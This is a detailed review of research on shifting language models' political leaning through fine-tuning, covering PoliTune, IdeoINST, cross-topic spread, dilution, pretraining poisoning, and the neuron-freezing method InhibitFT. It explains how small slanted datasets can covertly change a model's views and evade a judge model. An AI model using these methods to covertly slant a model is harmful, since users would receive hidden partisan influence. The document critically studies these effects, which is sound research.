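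Unstructured text may have failed because training on posts makes a model more likely to write similar posts, while a questionnaire tests what it writes after a question. The instruction data puts the same kind of opinion directly after a question. If this is right, the written answers in Rozado's training sets may have mattered more than the magazine articles. However, the evidence against unstructured text is a single plot of one model, and rambling replies may have hidden a shift, the same problem as with Rozado's base models.

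The replies differed much more visibly in quality. When asked whether protectionism is sometimes necessary, the Llama version trained on posts replied in lower case, "i don't think it's necessarily bad. i think it's necessary." The version trained on preference pairs gave a full argument for international cooperation and investment in education. After training on left-leaning posts, Mistral described its ideology as libertarian and ended with the stray words "can't afford it".

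### What PoliTune cannot separate

The posts and the pairs differed in author, training method and number of examples. Agiza and colleagues don't report a run that used Llama 3 70B's answers for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without the rejected answers. The improvement in coherence may have little to do with preference training, because a model imitates the style of its training text, whether that is lower-case complaints or tidy paragraphs.

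The GPT-4 scores come from very few questions. The paper lists five prompts, but two are identical, and the other three are about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. The duplicate may be an error, since Brown University's account also mentions a prompt about public education. Either way, the scores mostly measure attitudes to American parties and politicians, which could shift without much change in views on policy.

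Using GPT-4 as the judge is less of a problem here than in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, because a different model wrote the training answers. But a judge can still misclassify an answer because of its vocabulary. In one published sample, Llama's answer is "strongly agree" to the claim that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, conventionally a right-of-centre priority, but the justification given is a "more equitable economy for everyone". Another answer from the same model condemns the death penalty for perpetuating racial disparities, so it was presumably the left-leaning version. A judge that reads the prose might score the inflation answer as left, although a questionnaire that counts only "strongly agree" would score it as right.

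Synthetic answers may also be narrower than the opinions they replace. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025), the preprint of the five-position experiment, gives this as the reason for starting from politicians' real statements. A model trained on PoliTune's pairs learns Llama 3 70B's idea of a Republican or a Democrat, which could be a caricature.

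Agiza and colleagues show the gain in quality only through selected examples. They ran no task benchmark, so a fluent partisan model might be as accurate as the original or much worse.

### The same material in two formats

A fairer comparison keeps the text fixed and changes only the training method. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, using about 100,000 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates had written for a voting advice website. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning and another with preference pairs, both to answer as a member of a named party. In each pair, the preferred answer was a comment from the named party and the rejected answer was another party's comment on the same issue and in the same language. Candidates had written both comments, so any advantage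 from using preference pairs couldn't be due simply to better-written text.

They used ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. It adds a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, the version trained on preference pairs scored 0.64 and the fine-tuned version 0.38. ChatGPT 3.5, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.49. Human judges preferred the answers of the version trained on preference pairs in about 60% of comparisons, mainly because those answers represented the party more accurately, although they were often slightly less nuanced.

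This is better evidence for using opposed answers than anything in PoliTune, but it doesn't show that DPO works. Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO but dropped it after an initial look at its output, which was unsatisfactory. They did not tune its settings, so a more careful attempt might have worked. Their prompts also named a party, so the results measure how well a model can represent a party on request, not its default leaning.

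In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) used both methods to build models of Flemish parties from their 2019 manifestos. They first trained Gemma 3 27B on answers in each party's voice, then applied DPO with rejected answers that either argued for an opposing ideology or stayed non-committal. They argue that supervised fine-tuning leaves intact a model's tendency to give neutral answers, so a hostile question can bring it back, whereas DPO directly makes such answers less likely. This overstates the limits of supervised fine-tuning, which also makes neutral answers less likely, though it doesn't single them out. Van Mulders and colleagues leave measuring each stage's contribution to future work.

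They also worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities, so they limited DPO to three passes. Their learning rate was one sixtieth of PoliTune's. They give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much forgetting these precautions prevented.

Tone can matter even when the opinions stay the same. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics. One version of the answers used dry academic prose, and the other had the same content and structure in the conversational tone of a chatbot. On open questions scored by a judge model, the chatbot tone generally produced a smaller shift. On questionnaires it produced a larger one:

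| Measure | Untuned | Academic tone | Chatbot tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, economic score | −8.38 | −4.00 | +1.38 |
| American survey questions, closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans | +0.047 | +0.008 | −0.002 |
| German voting advice test, agreement with the pro-business FDP | 48.9% | 63.2% | 76.6% |

The Political Compass Test exaggerates some changes here because the researchers scored only the model's most likely option for each proposition, so a small change in probability can flip an answer. But the German test, which weights every option by its probability, also shows a clear gap between the tones. An experimenter using only a judge model would probably conclude that the academic version was more effective, the opposite of what the questionnaires alone would suggest. For left-leaning answers, the academic version moved the Political Compass Test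 score further, although GPT-4.1 started so far left that it had little room to move.

The academic prose may also have its own effect. Academic answers written to be balanced moved the economic score to −3.50, slightly further right than those written to be right-leaning. Unlike the other experiments on data formats, this one included a task benchmark. The economics models stayed within one percentage point of the untuned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that the political shift did not come from general damage to the models. However, GSM8K does not test whether they judge political texts as well as before.

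### Headlines and article text

News articles may be a poor source of slanted text for training. *Qbias* (Haak and Schaer, 2023) collected 21,747 articles from AllSides and used those labeled left or right to train 12 pairs of models, one left and one right in each pair. All were versions of DistilBERT, a small older model that fills in missing words. Four pairs learned from headlines, four from article text and four from both. Within each group, the pairs differed in how long they were trained and how the text was split.

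They hid a word in each of 100 political search queries and compared the ten likeliest replacements from the left and right models. An overlap of 1 means identical rankings, so a lower figure means that the two models had diverged more. Two experts also labelled the models' continuations of ten provocative phrases. For "Donald Trump is a", for example, the right model offered "hero" and the left one "fraud". Averaged over the four pairs in each group, the results are:

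| Training text | Overlap of left and right models | Biased predictions | Nonsensical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.56 | 41% | 4% |
| Article text | 0.74 | 20% | 8% |
| Both | 0.73 | 15% | 7% |

The experts agreed closely on which predictions were biased but hardly at all on which were nonsense, so the last column deserves little weight. Headlines otherwise had a consistent advantage. Even the least biased headline pair (33%) was more biased than the most biased article-text pair (28%).

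Haak and Schaer suggest that quotations are the main reason. Journalists often quote people they disagree with, so a model trained on left-leaning articles also learns to produce Republicans' words. They add that headlines are condensed and written to catch attention. Both explanations are reasonable, but there are others: much of an article is plain reporting, which could dilute the slanted wording, and the test used short phrases that look more like headlines than paragraphs. Retraining the models on articles without quotations would show how much the quotations matter, but Haak and Schaer did not try this.

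## How little slanted data is needed and how far the effect spreads

Most of the experiments so far used thousands of training examples covering many political subjects. *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tuned Llama 2 on 4.7 million tweets from each side. Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, later used about 1,000 short answers on a single topic and then tested the model on five others. The training moved GPT-3.5 from left to right on every topic tested, but the evidence for Llama 2 is patchier.

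### The IdeoINST questions and answers

IdeoINST, a dataset built by Chen and colleagues, has 6,156 opinion questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. It covers crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. The researchers started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave GPT-4 five questions at a time and had it write 20 new ones. They discarded any that were worded too much like an existing question, and repeated the process until each topic had at least 1,000.

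GPT-4 then wrote both answers to every question. Chen and colleagues told it to stay under 100 words and never name the political leaning, but to make it clear enough for an evaluator to infer. On whether to allow 3D-printed guns, for example, the left-leaning answer supports a ban because the guns can't be traced. The right-leaning answer cites the Second Amendment and supports allowing them with "responsible regulations". Chen and colleagues published the questions but withheld the answers to prevent misuse.

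Many of the right-leaning answers are mild. When GPT-4 classified the answers it had written, it labelled about 88% of the right-leaning ones on guns, the economy and immigration "right", but only 53% of those on race, 43% on gender and 35% on science. It labelled most of the others neutral. It labelled at least 97% of the left-leaning answers "left" on every topic except science, where it did so for 71%.

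A question about racial pay gaps belongs to both race and the economy, so a model trained on "race" could pick up economic opinions directly. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether each question was related to any of the other five topics, and removed the overlapping questions from the training set. They kept these questions in the test sets, so a model trained only on race could still be tested on the pay gap question as part of the economy topic, which would make the effect appear to spread further than it did.

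### From race to science

Chen and colleagues made three passes over the data with Llama-2-7B and two with GPT-3.5. With *S* as the bias score (right-leaning share minus left-leaning share),

shift = *S*(tuned) − *S*(original)

On the economy, 87.0% of GPT-3.5's original answers leaned left and 9.1% leaned right, so *S* was 0.091 − 0.870 = −0.779. After training on right-leaning answers about the economy, 1.5% of its answers leaned left and 95.4% leaned right, so *S* rose to +0.939. That is a shift of 1.718, out of a largest possible shift of 1.779.

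The scores below come from the published shares of left and right answers, before and after right-leaning training:

| Topic tested | GPT-3.5, untuned | Trained on that topic | Trained on race | Llama-2-7B, untuned | Trained on that topic | Trained on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | −0.11 | +0.92 | +0.83 | −0.06 | +0.86 | +0.39 |
| Economy | −0.78 | +0.94 | +0.84 | −0.66 | +0.88 | +0.68 |
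| Gender | −0.85 | +0.49 | +0.45 | −0.78 | +0.34 | +0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.02 | +0.88 | +0.09 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.69 | +0.69 | −0.83 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.43 | +0.35 | 0.00 | +0.34 | +0.16 |

For GPT-3.5, the topic of the training answers hardly mattered. Training on race shifted its answers on each of the other five topics 91% to 97% as much as training on that topic did. Overlapping questions could explain this only if they were very common. For Llama, the range was wider, from 12% on immigration to 87% on the economy.

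Chen and colleagues single out the spread from race to science in GPT-3.5. After training on right-leaning answers about race alone, the model shifted 0.86 to the right on science. Left-leaning answers about science fell from 56.5% to 6.0%, while right-leaning ones rose from 4.8% to 40.5%, so more of the shift came from losing left-leaning answers than from gaining right-leaning ones. Just over half of the answers were neutral after training. Still, the science training data, which consists of GPT-4's right-leaning answers, scores only +0.34, and GPT-3.5 ended up as far right on science as that data.

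Training on right-leaning science answers also moved GPT-3.5 from −0.78 to +0.83 on the economy, even though GPT-4 had labelled nearly two-thirds of those answers neutral. Either a faint slant is enough to cause this shift, or the answers have a slant that GPT-4 didn't detect. In both cases, a developer who screened training data with a judge model could miss how the data would change a model's political leaning.

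Llama's results also include counterexamples. After right-leaning training on immigration, its score on guns moved left, from −0.06 to −0.25. Chen and colleagues open their paper with an example of cross-topic spread that uses the same two topics but shows a move to the right. GPT-3.5's score did move right, from −0.11 to +0.64. Training on right-leaning answers about guns barely changed Llama's scores on immigration and science.

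### A hundred examples, or one in fifty

Chen and colleagues tested smaller training sets on Llama only. They trained it on answers about gender and measured the effect on the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning answers, the scores on the economy and race came close to −1, but they had little room to move because they started at −0.66 and −0.83. The immigration score shifted further, from about zero to about −0.7. With 100 right-leaning answers, Llama moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration, where even 1,000 answers brought it only to +0.22.

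A hundred examples were therefore enough in most of these cases, though not all. At Llama's batch size of 16, three passes over 100 examples update the weights only about 21 times.

Chen and colleagues also diluted the slanted answers by adding 1,000 answers about gender to Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general-purpose instructions and responses. Only about 2% of the mixture was slanted, but Llama's scores still shifted substantially in the intended direction. The model still trained on 1,000 slanted answers, ten times as many as in the smallest run, so this does not show that a handful of them in a large dataset would have the same effect. They did not try 100 slanted answers among 52,000.

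Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone moved Llama somewhat to the left, and *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that fine-tuning itself can change questionnaire scores. A model trained on slanted data mixed with neutral data should therefore be compared with one trained only on the neutral part, which Chen and colleagues included.

Dilution worked much better in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. Training GPT-4.1 on 200 slanted economics answers shifted its average score on ten other subjects by 0.20 in the intended direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing in 200 generic answers cut the leftward shift to 0.10 and the rightward one to 0.02. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, saw a large effect when only 2% of the data was slanted. But they used five times as many slanted answers, and theirs were openly about politics, while the economics answers were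 dry and technical, so their result doesn't establish 2% as a general threshold.

### Checks on the judge

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of other raters, mostly using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with GPT-4 was 0.70 to 0.73 for three human annotators, 0.82 for Llama-2-70B and 0.68 for Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4's labels had F1 scores of 0.92 for "left", 0.85 for "right" and only 0.42 for "neutral" when compared with one annotator's labels for 180 answers.

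Agreement was good on which side an answer takes but poor on whether it takes a side at all. The poor agreement matters little for GPT-3.5 on the economy, where few answers were neutral, but it matters more for science and gender. The human annotators also labelled IdeoINST answers written by GPT-4, so their labels don't establish how well GPT-4 classifies answers from a tuned Llama.

In a more demanding check, Chen and colleagues gave the tuned models new questions, the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, and had a new judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the replies. After right-leaning training, GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training topic, and Llama by 0.03 to 0.34. The lowest figure, for training on race, is equivalent to one of the 62 replies switching from left to right. The same training had shifted Llama by 1.34 on IdeoINST's economy questions. The effect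 of left-leaning training carried over well to the new questions in both models, with shifts of 0.35 to 0.71.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the manipulation generalises in both models. That conclusion is fair for GPT-3.5 but overstated for Llama's shifts to the right, where most of the effect disappeared when the questions and the judge changed.

Scoring the replies with the questionnaire's own method also showed the models moving in the expected directions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) argues that the Political Compass Test is not a valid survey instrument and exaggerates the bias of GPT-3.5. This matters more for claims about where a model stands than for comparisons of a model before and after training.

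### A position, a style or a willingness to answer

The best evidence that tuned models learn more than stock phrases comes from single-letter answers, which leave no room for phrasing. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, GPT-4.1 gave such answers to 159 questions, each with a left-coded and a right-coded option. The untuned model picked the left-coded option 70% of the time. This fell to 42% after training on right-leaning economics answers and rose to 86% after training on left-leaning ones. Few of the questions involved economics.

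These figures average over both orders of the options because GPT-4.1 tends to favour the first one, and the right-coded option originally always came first. With the original order alone, the rightward shift looked like 38 points instead of 27.

The same researchers tried putting five of the training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With right-leaning examples, this reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions (0.21, against 0.26 with fine-tuning) but almost none of it on other subjects. Continuing in the style of the examples therefore doesn't explain why the effect of fine-tuning spreads to other subjects. The evidence for this is weaker with left-leaning examples, because putting them in the prompt also reproduced most of the spread.

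Another concern is that partisan training teaches a model to take sides at all, which may be the most visible effect in ordinary use. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) put 105 political statements to GPT-3.5 and let it reply freely. It avoided taking a position 92.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a version trained on liberal material and 1.7% for a conservative version.

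Chen and colleagues largely bypassed this behaviour, because their test prompt told the model to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". They therefore measured which side a model takes when told to take one. The prompt also explains some of their baselines. Llama scored close to neutral on immigration (−0.02) because its left-leaning answers (50%) and right-leaning answers (48%) nearly cancelled out. Only 2% of its answers were neutral.

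Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows that a change in a model's political answers can be mistaken for a change in its leaning. Terry trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one on 99 teams from the American South and the other on 98 from coastal states, and expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both versions' political answers changed considerably. The untuned model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both tuned versions sometimes rated theirs at 1. But the two versions gave similar answers, showed no clear conservative or liberal leaning, and often explained themselves incoherently or contradictorily.

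Support for gun rights increased in both Terry's southern and coastal versions. If Terry had trained only the southern one, the increase could have been mistaken for southern conservatism. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or become noisier. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they trained each model in both directions, and the left and right versions moved apart.

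Small sets of apparently harmless preferences can give a model a political lean. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training on 100 short answers favouring country music moved GPT-4.1 from the libertarian left of the Political Compass Test to the authoritarian right, at +3.4 and +6.1. Answers to the same questions that favoured hip-hop, pop and indie moved it slightly further left. The music answers often include reasons, such as a preference for "lyrics that aren't filthy", while Terry's answers are only team names. That may be why only the music answers produced a lean, although the models and training settings also differed.

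### Newer models

The spread from one topic to others also occurs in newer models than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues repeated the single-topic training with IdeoINST on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models, found the same spread, and traced it to neurons that influence several topics at once.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* is the broadest follow-up and also fixes the main weakness in the original design. Claude models wrote the training answers and GPT-4.1 scored the results. As a check, judges from three other model families also scored them, and the shifts they measured correlated at 0.98 or higher with those GPT-4.1 measured. After fine-tuning on 200 economics answers, GPT-4.1 shifted in the intended direction on all ten other subjects tested, including criminal justice, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Its answers to questions such as whether jigsaw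 puzzles are relaxing barely changed.

Smaller sets still produced most of the effect. Sixty-two answers about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the shift, and 50 answers on workplace policy, written in the voice of a diversity-minded consultant, produced 90% of the leftward shift.

Human-written text can also shift a model's political leaning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers copied word for word from think-tank websites, 147 from the right and 92 from the left. The average shifts were 0.07 to the right and 0.11 to the left. The left-leaning set included some of the tested subjects, so this is weaker evidence that the effect spreads to other subjects.

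The replication on Gemma 3 12B was less convincing. Left-leaning economics answers shifted the model by 0.09 and right-leaning ones by 0.04. Balanced answers moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning answers did, so the 0.04 shift is hard to attribute to the slant of the data. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

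### Does size make a model easier to shift?

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. After the same training, GPT-3.5 had the most extreme scores, followed by Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. But these models differ in much more than size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, and its fine-tuning service may use quite different settings from those used for Llama. Only the two Llama models can be compared fairly, and that comparison is inconclusive because the larger one shifted less to the left and more to the right. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its stronger left lean at the start.

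Later work supports the idea that larger models have a wider political range, at least when prompted. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered the Political Compass Test as 200,000 personas. Qwen2.5-72B's answers covered 37% of the compass, compared with 14% for a smaller model from the same family.

A larger model may also lose a slant more easily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added text favouring one side of a comparison to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the smallest model chose the favoured side 18.6 percentage points more often than a model trained without it. Ordinary instruction tuning reduced that gap to 7.4 points, 40% of the original, while the two largest models kept less than 15% of theirs. Both findings would make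 sense if larger models respond more strongly to whatever training comes last, in which case a large model that is easy to slant should also be easy to correct. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has run the matching experiment with IdeoINST on several sizes of one recent model family.

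## Keeping a political shift within one topic

Cross-topic spread is a problem for a developer who wants to change a model's leaning on only one subject. Zhang and colleagues looked for its cause in four open models and found a set of neurons that changed most regardless of the training topic. Freezing those neurons during training cut the spread by about a third. It is less clear that these neurons are specifically political, or that the method leaves a model as accurate as before.

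The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, whose names end with their approximate size in billions of parameters. Before tuning, they leaned left on nearly every IdeoINST topic. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.78 on both race and the economy and −0.21 on science. Only one of the 24 starting scores was above zero, Llama-3.2-3B's +0.10 on crime.

### Comparing left and right copies

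Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The neurons in this experiment belong to the feed-forward part. For each token, it computes

output = Σ *a*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ, summed over all neurons *i* in the layer

The activation *a*ᵢ is a number that measures how strongly neuron *i* responds to the token in its context. The vector *d*ᵢ holds the neuron's output weights, which are the same for every token. A neuron therefore always shifts the model's prediction along the same line, and its activation determines how far. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons.

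Zhang and colleagues adapted their search from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared models before and after safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on one IdeoINST topic, one on the left-leaning answers and the other on the right-leaning ones. Both copies then processed the same questions followed by the same answers. Using identical text matters because a neuron's activation also depends on the words it processes. For each neuron, the difference score is

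score = √[ Σ (*a*_right − *a*_left)² / *N* ]

where *a*_right and *a*_left are its activations in the two copies at the same token. The sum runs over every token of every answer, and *N* is the total number of those tokens. If a neuron's activations differ by 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.1 on a four-token answer, the squares add up to 0.36, their mean is 0.09 and the score is 0.3. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures how much the copies differ and not which of them activates the neuron more.

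For each of the six topics, Zhang and colleagues listed the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They call a neuron "general" if it is on all six lists and "topic-specific" if it is on only some of them. "Topic-specific" is a loose name, since a neuron on five lists counts as topic-specific for each of those five topics.

General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons (roughly 20,000 in Llama-3.1-8B), and topic-specific ones about 0.65% (roughly 3,000). About 87% of each topic's list was therefore common to all six topics. Six random lists of this length would probably not share any neurons, so the overlap is not due to chance.

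It may not be due to politics either. The score doesn't adjust for a neuron's usual level of activity, so neurons with large activations can reach the top 5% more easily on any topic. The left and right answers may also differ in tone or in how firmly they take a side, and these differences could recur across topics. A good check would be to train two copies that differ in something non-political, such as formal and casual answers about cooking, and see whether the same neurons score highest.

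Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the neurons that changed most in safety training overlapped heavily with those that changed most in helpfulness training, and much less with those that changed most in reasoning training. Copying the activations of the roughly 15,000 neurons common to safety and helpfulness from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe, so the same neurons affected both behaviours. The general political neurons could likewise affect other behaviours.

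Most of the political neurons were in the last layers of the models. In the version published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues place these neurons in the "middle and later layers".

### Copying activations into the original model

A neuron can change a lot during training and still have little effect on the model's answers. Activation patching tests for an effect by replacing activations in one run of a model with activations recorded in another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher records one component's activation on that prompt, then inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component is important for producing that answer.

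In the political experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the right-leaning copy on a question and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the original model on the same question, repeatedly replacing its activations for those neurons with the recorded ones as it generated its answer. They tested this on 100 IdeoINST questions per topic, the Political Compass Test and the 29-statement IDRlabs Ideologies Test.

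Patching the general neurons moved the original models to the right on all topics. Patching one topic's specific neurons clearly moved the answers on that topic but had only a small effect on the others. The second result is better evidence that the two sets of neurons have different roles, because the general set is almost seven times as large and might have a broader effect for that reason alone. Each topic-specific patch replaces the same neurons whatever the question, so the number of neurons can't explain why the answers move on one topic and hardly move on the others.

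Garbled answers could also explain the shift from patching general neurons. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no "neutral" label, so if it split garbled answers evenly between "left" and "right", Llama-3.1-8B's score on race would rise from −0.78 to zero. A score well above zero would be much harder to explain this way.

Mixing two models could plausibly cause such damage. The method of Chen, Wang and colleagues requires fine-tuning that preserves what each neuron means, so they fine-tuned by rescaling activations and left the underlying weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe no such restriction. If ordinary fine-tuning changed a neuron's output weights, its new activation may have a different effect when combined with the old weights. Zhang and Nanda raise a related concern that adding random noise to a prompt in patching experiments may push a model into internal states it would never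 normally reach. In one test, the largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with a similar prompt swapped in.

In the safety experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues ran two checks that would help here. They patched random neurons, with the same number in each layer as in the safety set, and found no effect. They also measured how well the patched models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text and found little damage. Zhang and colleagues report neither check for their patched models.

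### Freezing the general neurons

InhibitFT, Zhang and colleagues' method for limiting the spread, fine-tunes the model on one topic while blocking updates to the general neurons' output weights. The remaining neurons and the model's attention components can still learn. Attention may also carry political leaning, since Gurgurov and colleagues shifted models' Political Compass Test scores in five languages by changing only attention activations, without fine-tuning. The general neurons' activations can also change during InhibitFT, because training can alter earlier layers.

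To measure the spread, Zhang and colleagues used the root mean square error (RMSE) between the tuned and original models' scores:

RMSE = √[ Σ (*S*_tuned − *S*_original)² / 5 ]

The sum covers the five topics that were not in the training data. An RMSE of zero means their scores stayed the same. RMSE gives extra weight to large shifts, so shifts of 0.2 on four topics and 1.0 on the fifth give an RMSE of 0.48, although the average shift is 0.36. A move to the left raises the RMSE as much as an equal move to the right.

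These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after right-leaning training. The averages and percentages are calculations from the published figures:

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen | Reduction with InhibitFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
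| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |

InhibitFT reduced the spread for every training topic, nearly halving it for crime but barely changing it for science. On a test with 100 questions per topic, one answer that switches sides moves a topic's score by 0.02, so the science reduction of 0.042 equals about two switched answers per topic.

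Freezing random neurons did not reduce the spread at all in this model, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters. It increased the spread from race by 0.200, almost as much as InhibitFT's average reduction, which would be a surprisingly large effect for an arbitrary set of neurons. The table gives the same figure, 0.717, for race and the economy, so one of them could be a copying error. If not, results may vary a lot between training runs, and the table has no error bars or repeated runs to rule this out. Freezing random neurons made little difference in the other three models.

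A stricter control would also choose its neurons from the same layers as the general neurons, which are mostly in the last layers. Zhang and colleagues say only that the control neurons were randomly selected. If they were spread evenly through the model, the comparison can't show whether the effect comes from freezing political neurons or from freezing neurons in late layers.

InhibitFT might also reduce the spread simply by weakening the training, because it freezes the neurons that would otherwise change most. The RMSE would not show this because it leaves out the training topic. Zhang and colleagues report that the shift on the training topic remained, but they show this only in charts. A more informative test would be to shorten ordinary fine-tuning until it shifted the model as much on the training topic as InhibitFT does, and then compare the spread.

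### What the reported 20% means

Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as a 20% average reduction in cross-topic spread. A reader would probably take this to mean that the spread fell by a fifth, but for Llama-3.1-8B the average RMSE fell from 0.63 to 0.42, or by a third. The reported 20.6% is the difference of 0.21 points written as a percentage. Averages calculated from the tables for all four models show the same problem:

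| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Fall in points | Relative fall | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.207 | 33% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.152 | 40% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.199 | 38% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.198 | 35% | 19.8% |

For three models, the reported figure closely matches the fall in points. The 20.3% reported for Llama-3.2-3B matches neither the fall in points nor the relative fall, so it is probably a mistake. The headline figure therefore understates the relative fall, but 60% to 67% of the spread remains with InhibitFT.

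The paper's explanation is harder to reconcile with the results of freezing more neurons. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the six lists from the top 2.5% of neurons to the top 25%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average RMSE was 0.51 at 2.5%, 0.42 at both 5% and 7.5%, and 0.58 at 25%. The 25% lists include every neuron on the 5% lists, yet freezing the additional neurons removed about three-quarters of the benefit.

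Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer lists of neurons no longer separate general neurons from topic-specific ones. That could explain why a model would learn the training topic less well, but not why the shift spreads to other topics again while the original general neurons are still frozen. Perhaps training with fewer available neurons changes the rest of the model more, including attention. If so, the shift spreads easily through the general neurons but can also spread through other parts of the model.

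The experiment also gives InhibitFT an advantage that a developer might not have. Zhang and colleagues identified the general neurons using all six topics, including the five on which they then measured the spread. A developer who trains a model on crime can't list every subject that might be affected. A fairer test would identify the neurons using five topics and measure the spread to a sixth. Zhang and colleagues also tested InhibitFT only with right-leaning training, so it may work differently for shifts to the left.

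Diluting the training data is much simpler, because it doesn't require twelve extra fine-tuned copies to find the neurons. In the dilution test from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, GPT-4.1 still shifted significantly on two of the ten other subjects after training on right-leaning answers, and on all ten after training on left-leaning ones. The models, data and measures differ too much to say which method works better, but dilution is an obvious baseline that Zhang and colleagues did not include.

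More precise control may be possible without changing any weights. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found directions in the internal activity of eight open models that separate easily confused political concepts. Adjusting the activity along these directions steered the models' answers towards chosen leanings.

### Are the answers still useful?

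Zhang and colleagues claim that InhibitFT causes "no loss in overall utility". They base this on two automatic scores, both of which are supposed to be higher for better answers. The first is meant to rate the grammar of the model's answers. It is named after CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. They use the second to rate how relevant an answer is to its question. It is named after MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the other.

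For Llama-3.1-8B on IdeoINST, the CoLA score averages 0.038 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.039 with InhibitFT. The MNLI score averages 0.072 and 0.070, respectively. These differences are tiny, so InhibitFT does about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on both measures.

But the main table has no row for the untuned model, so it can't show whether either kind of training made the answers worse. The untuned model's score would also help readers interpret the CoLA scores, which are very low. If CoLA runs from 0 to 1, a score of 0.04 should mean that almost every answer is ungrammatical, which is unlikely for these models. The score may instead have been the probability that an answer is unacceptable, in which case lower would be better.

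The MNLI score is a doubtful measure of relevance too. An answer that firmly rejects a proposition contradicts it but is still relevant. If the score is the probability that the answer supports the proposition, it will change with the model's political stance. Neither score changed much even when the lists covered the top 25% of neurons. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that freezing is harmless, but the scores may just be insensitive.

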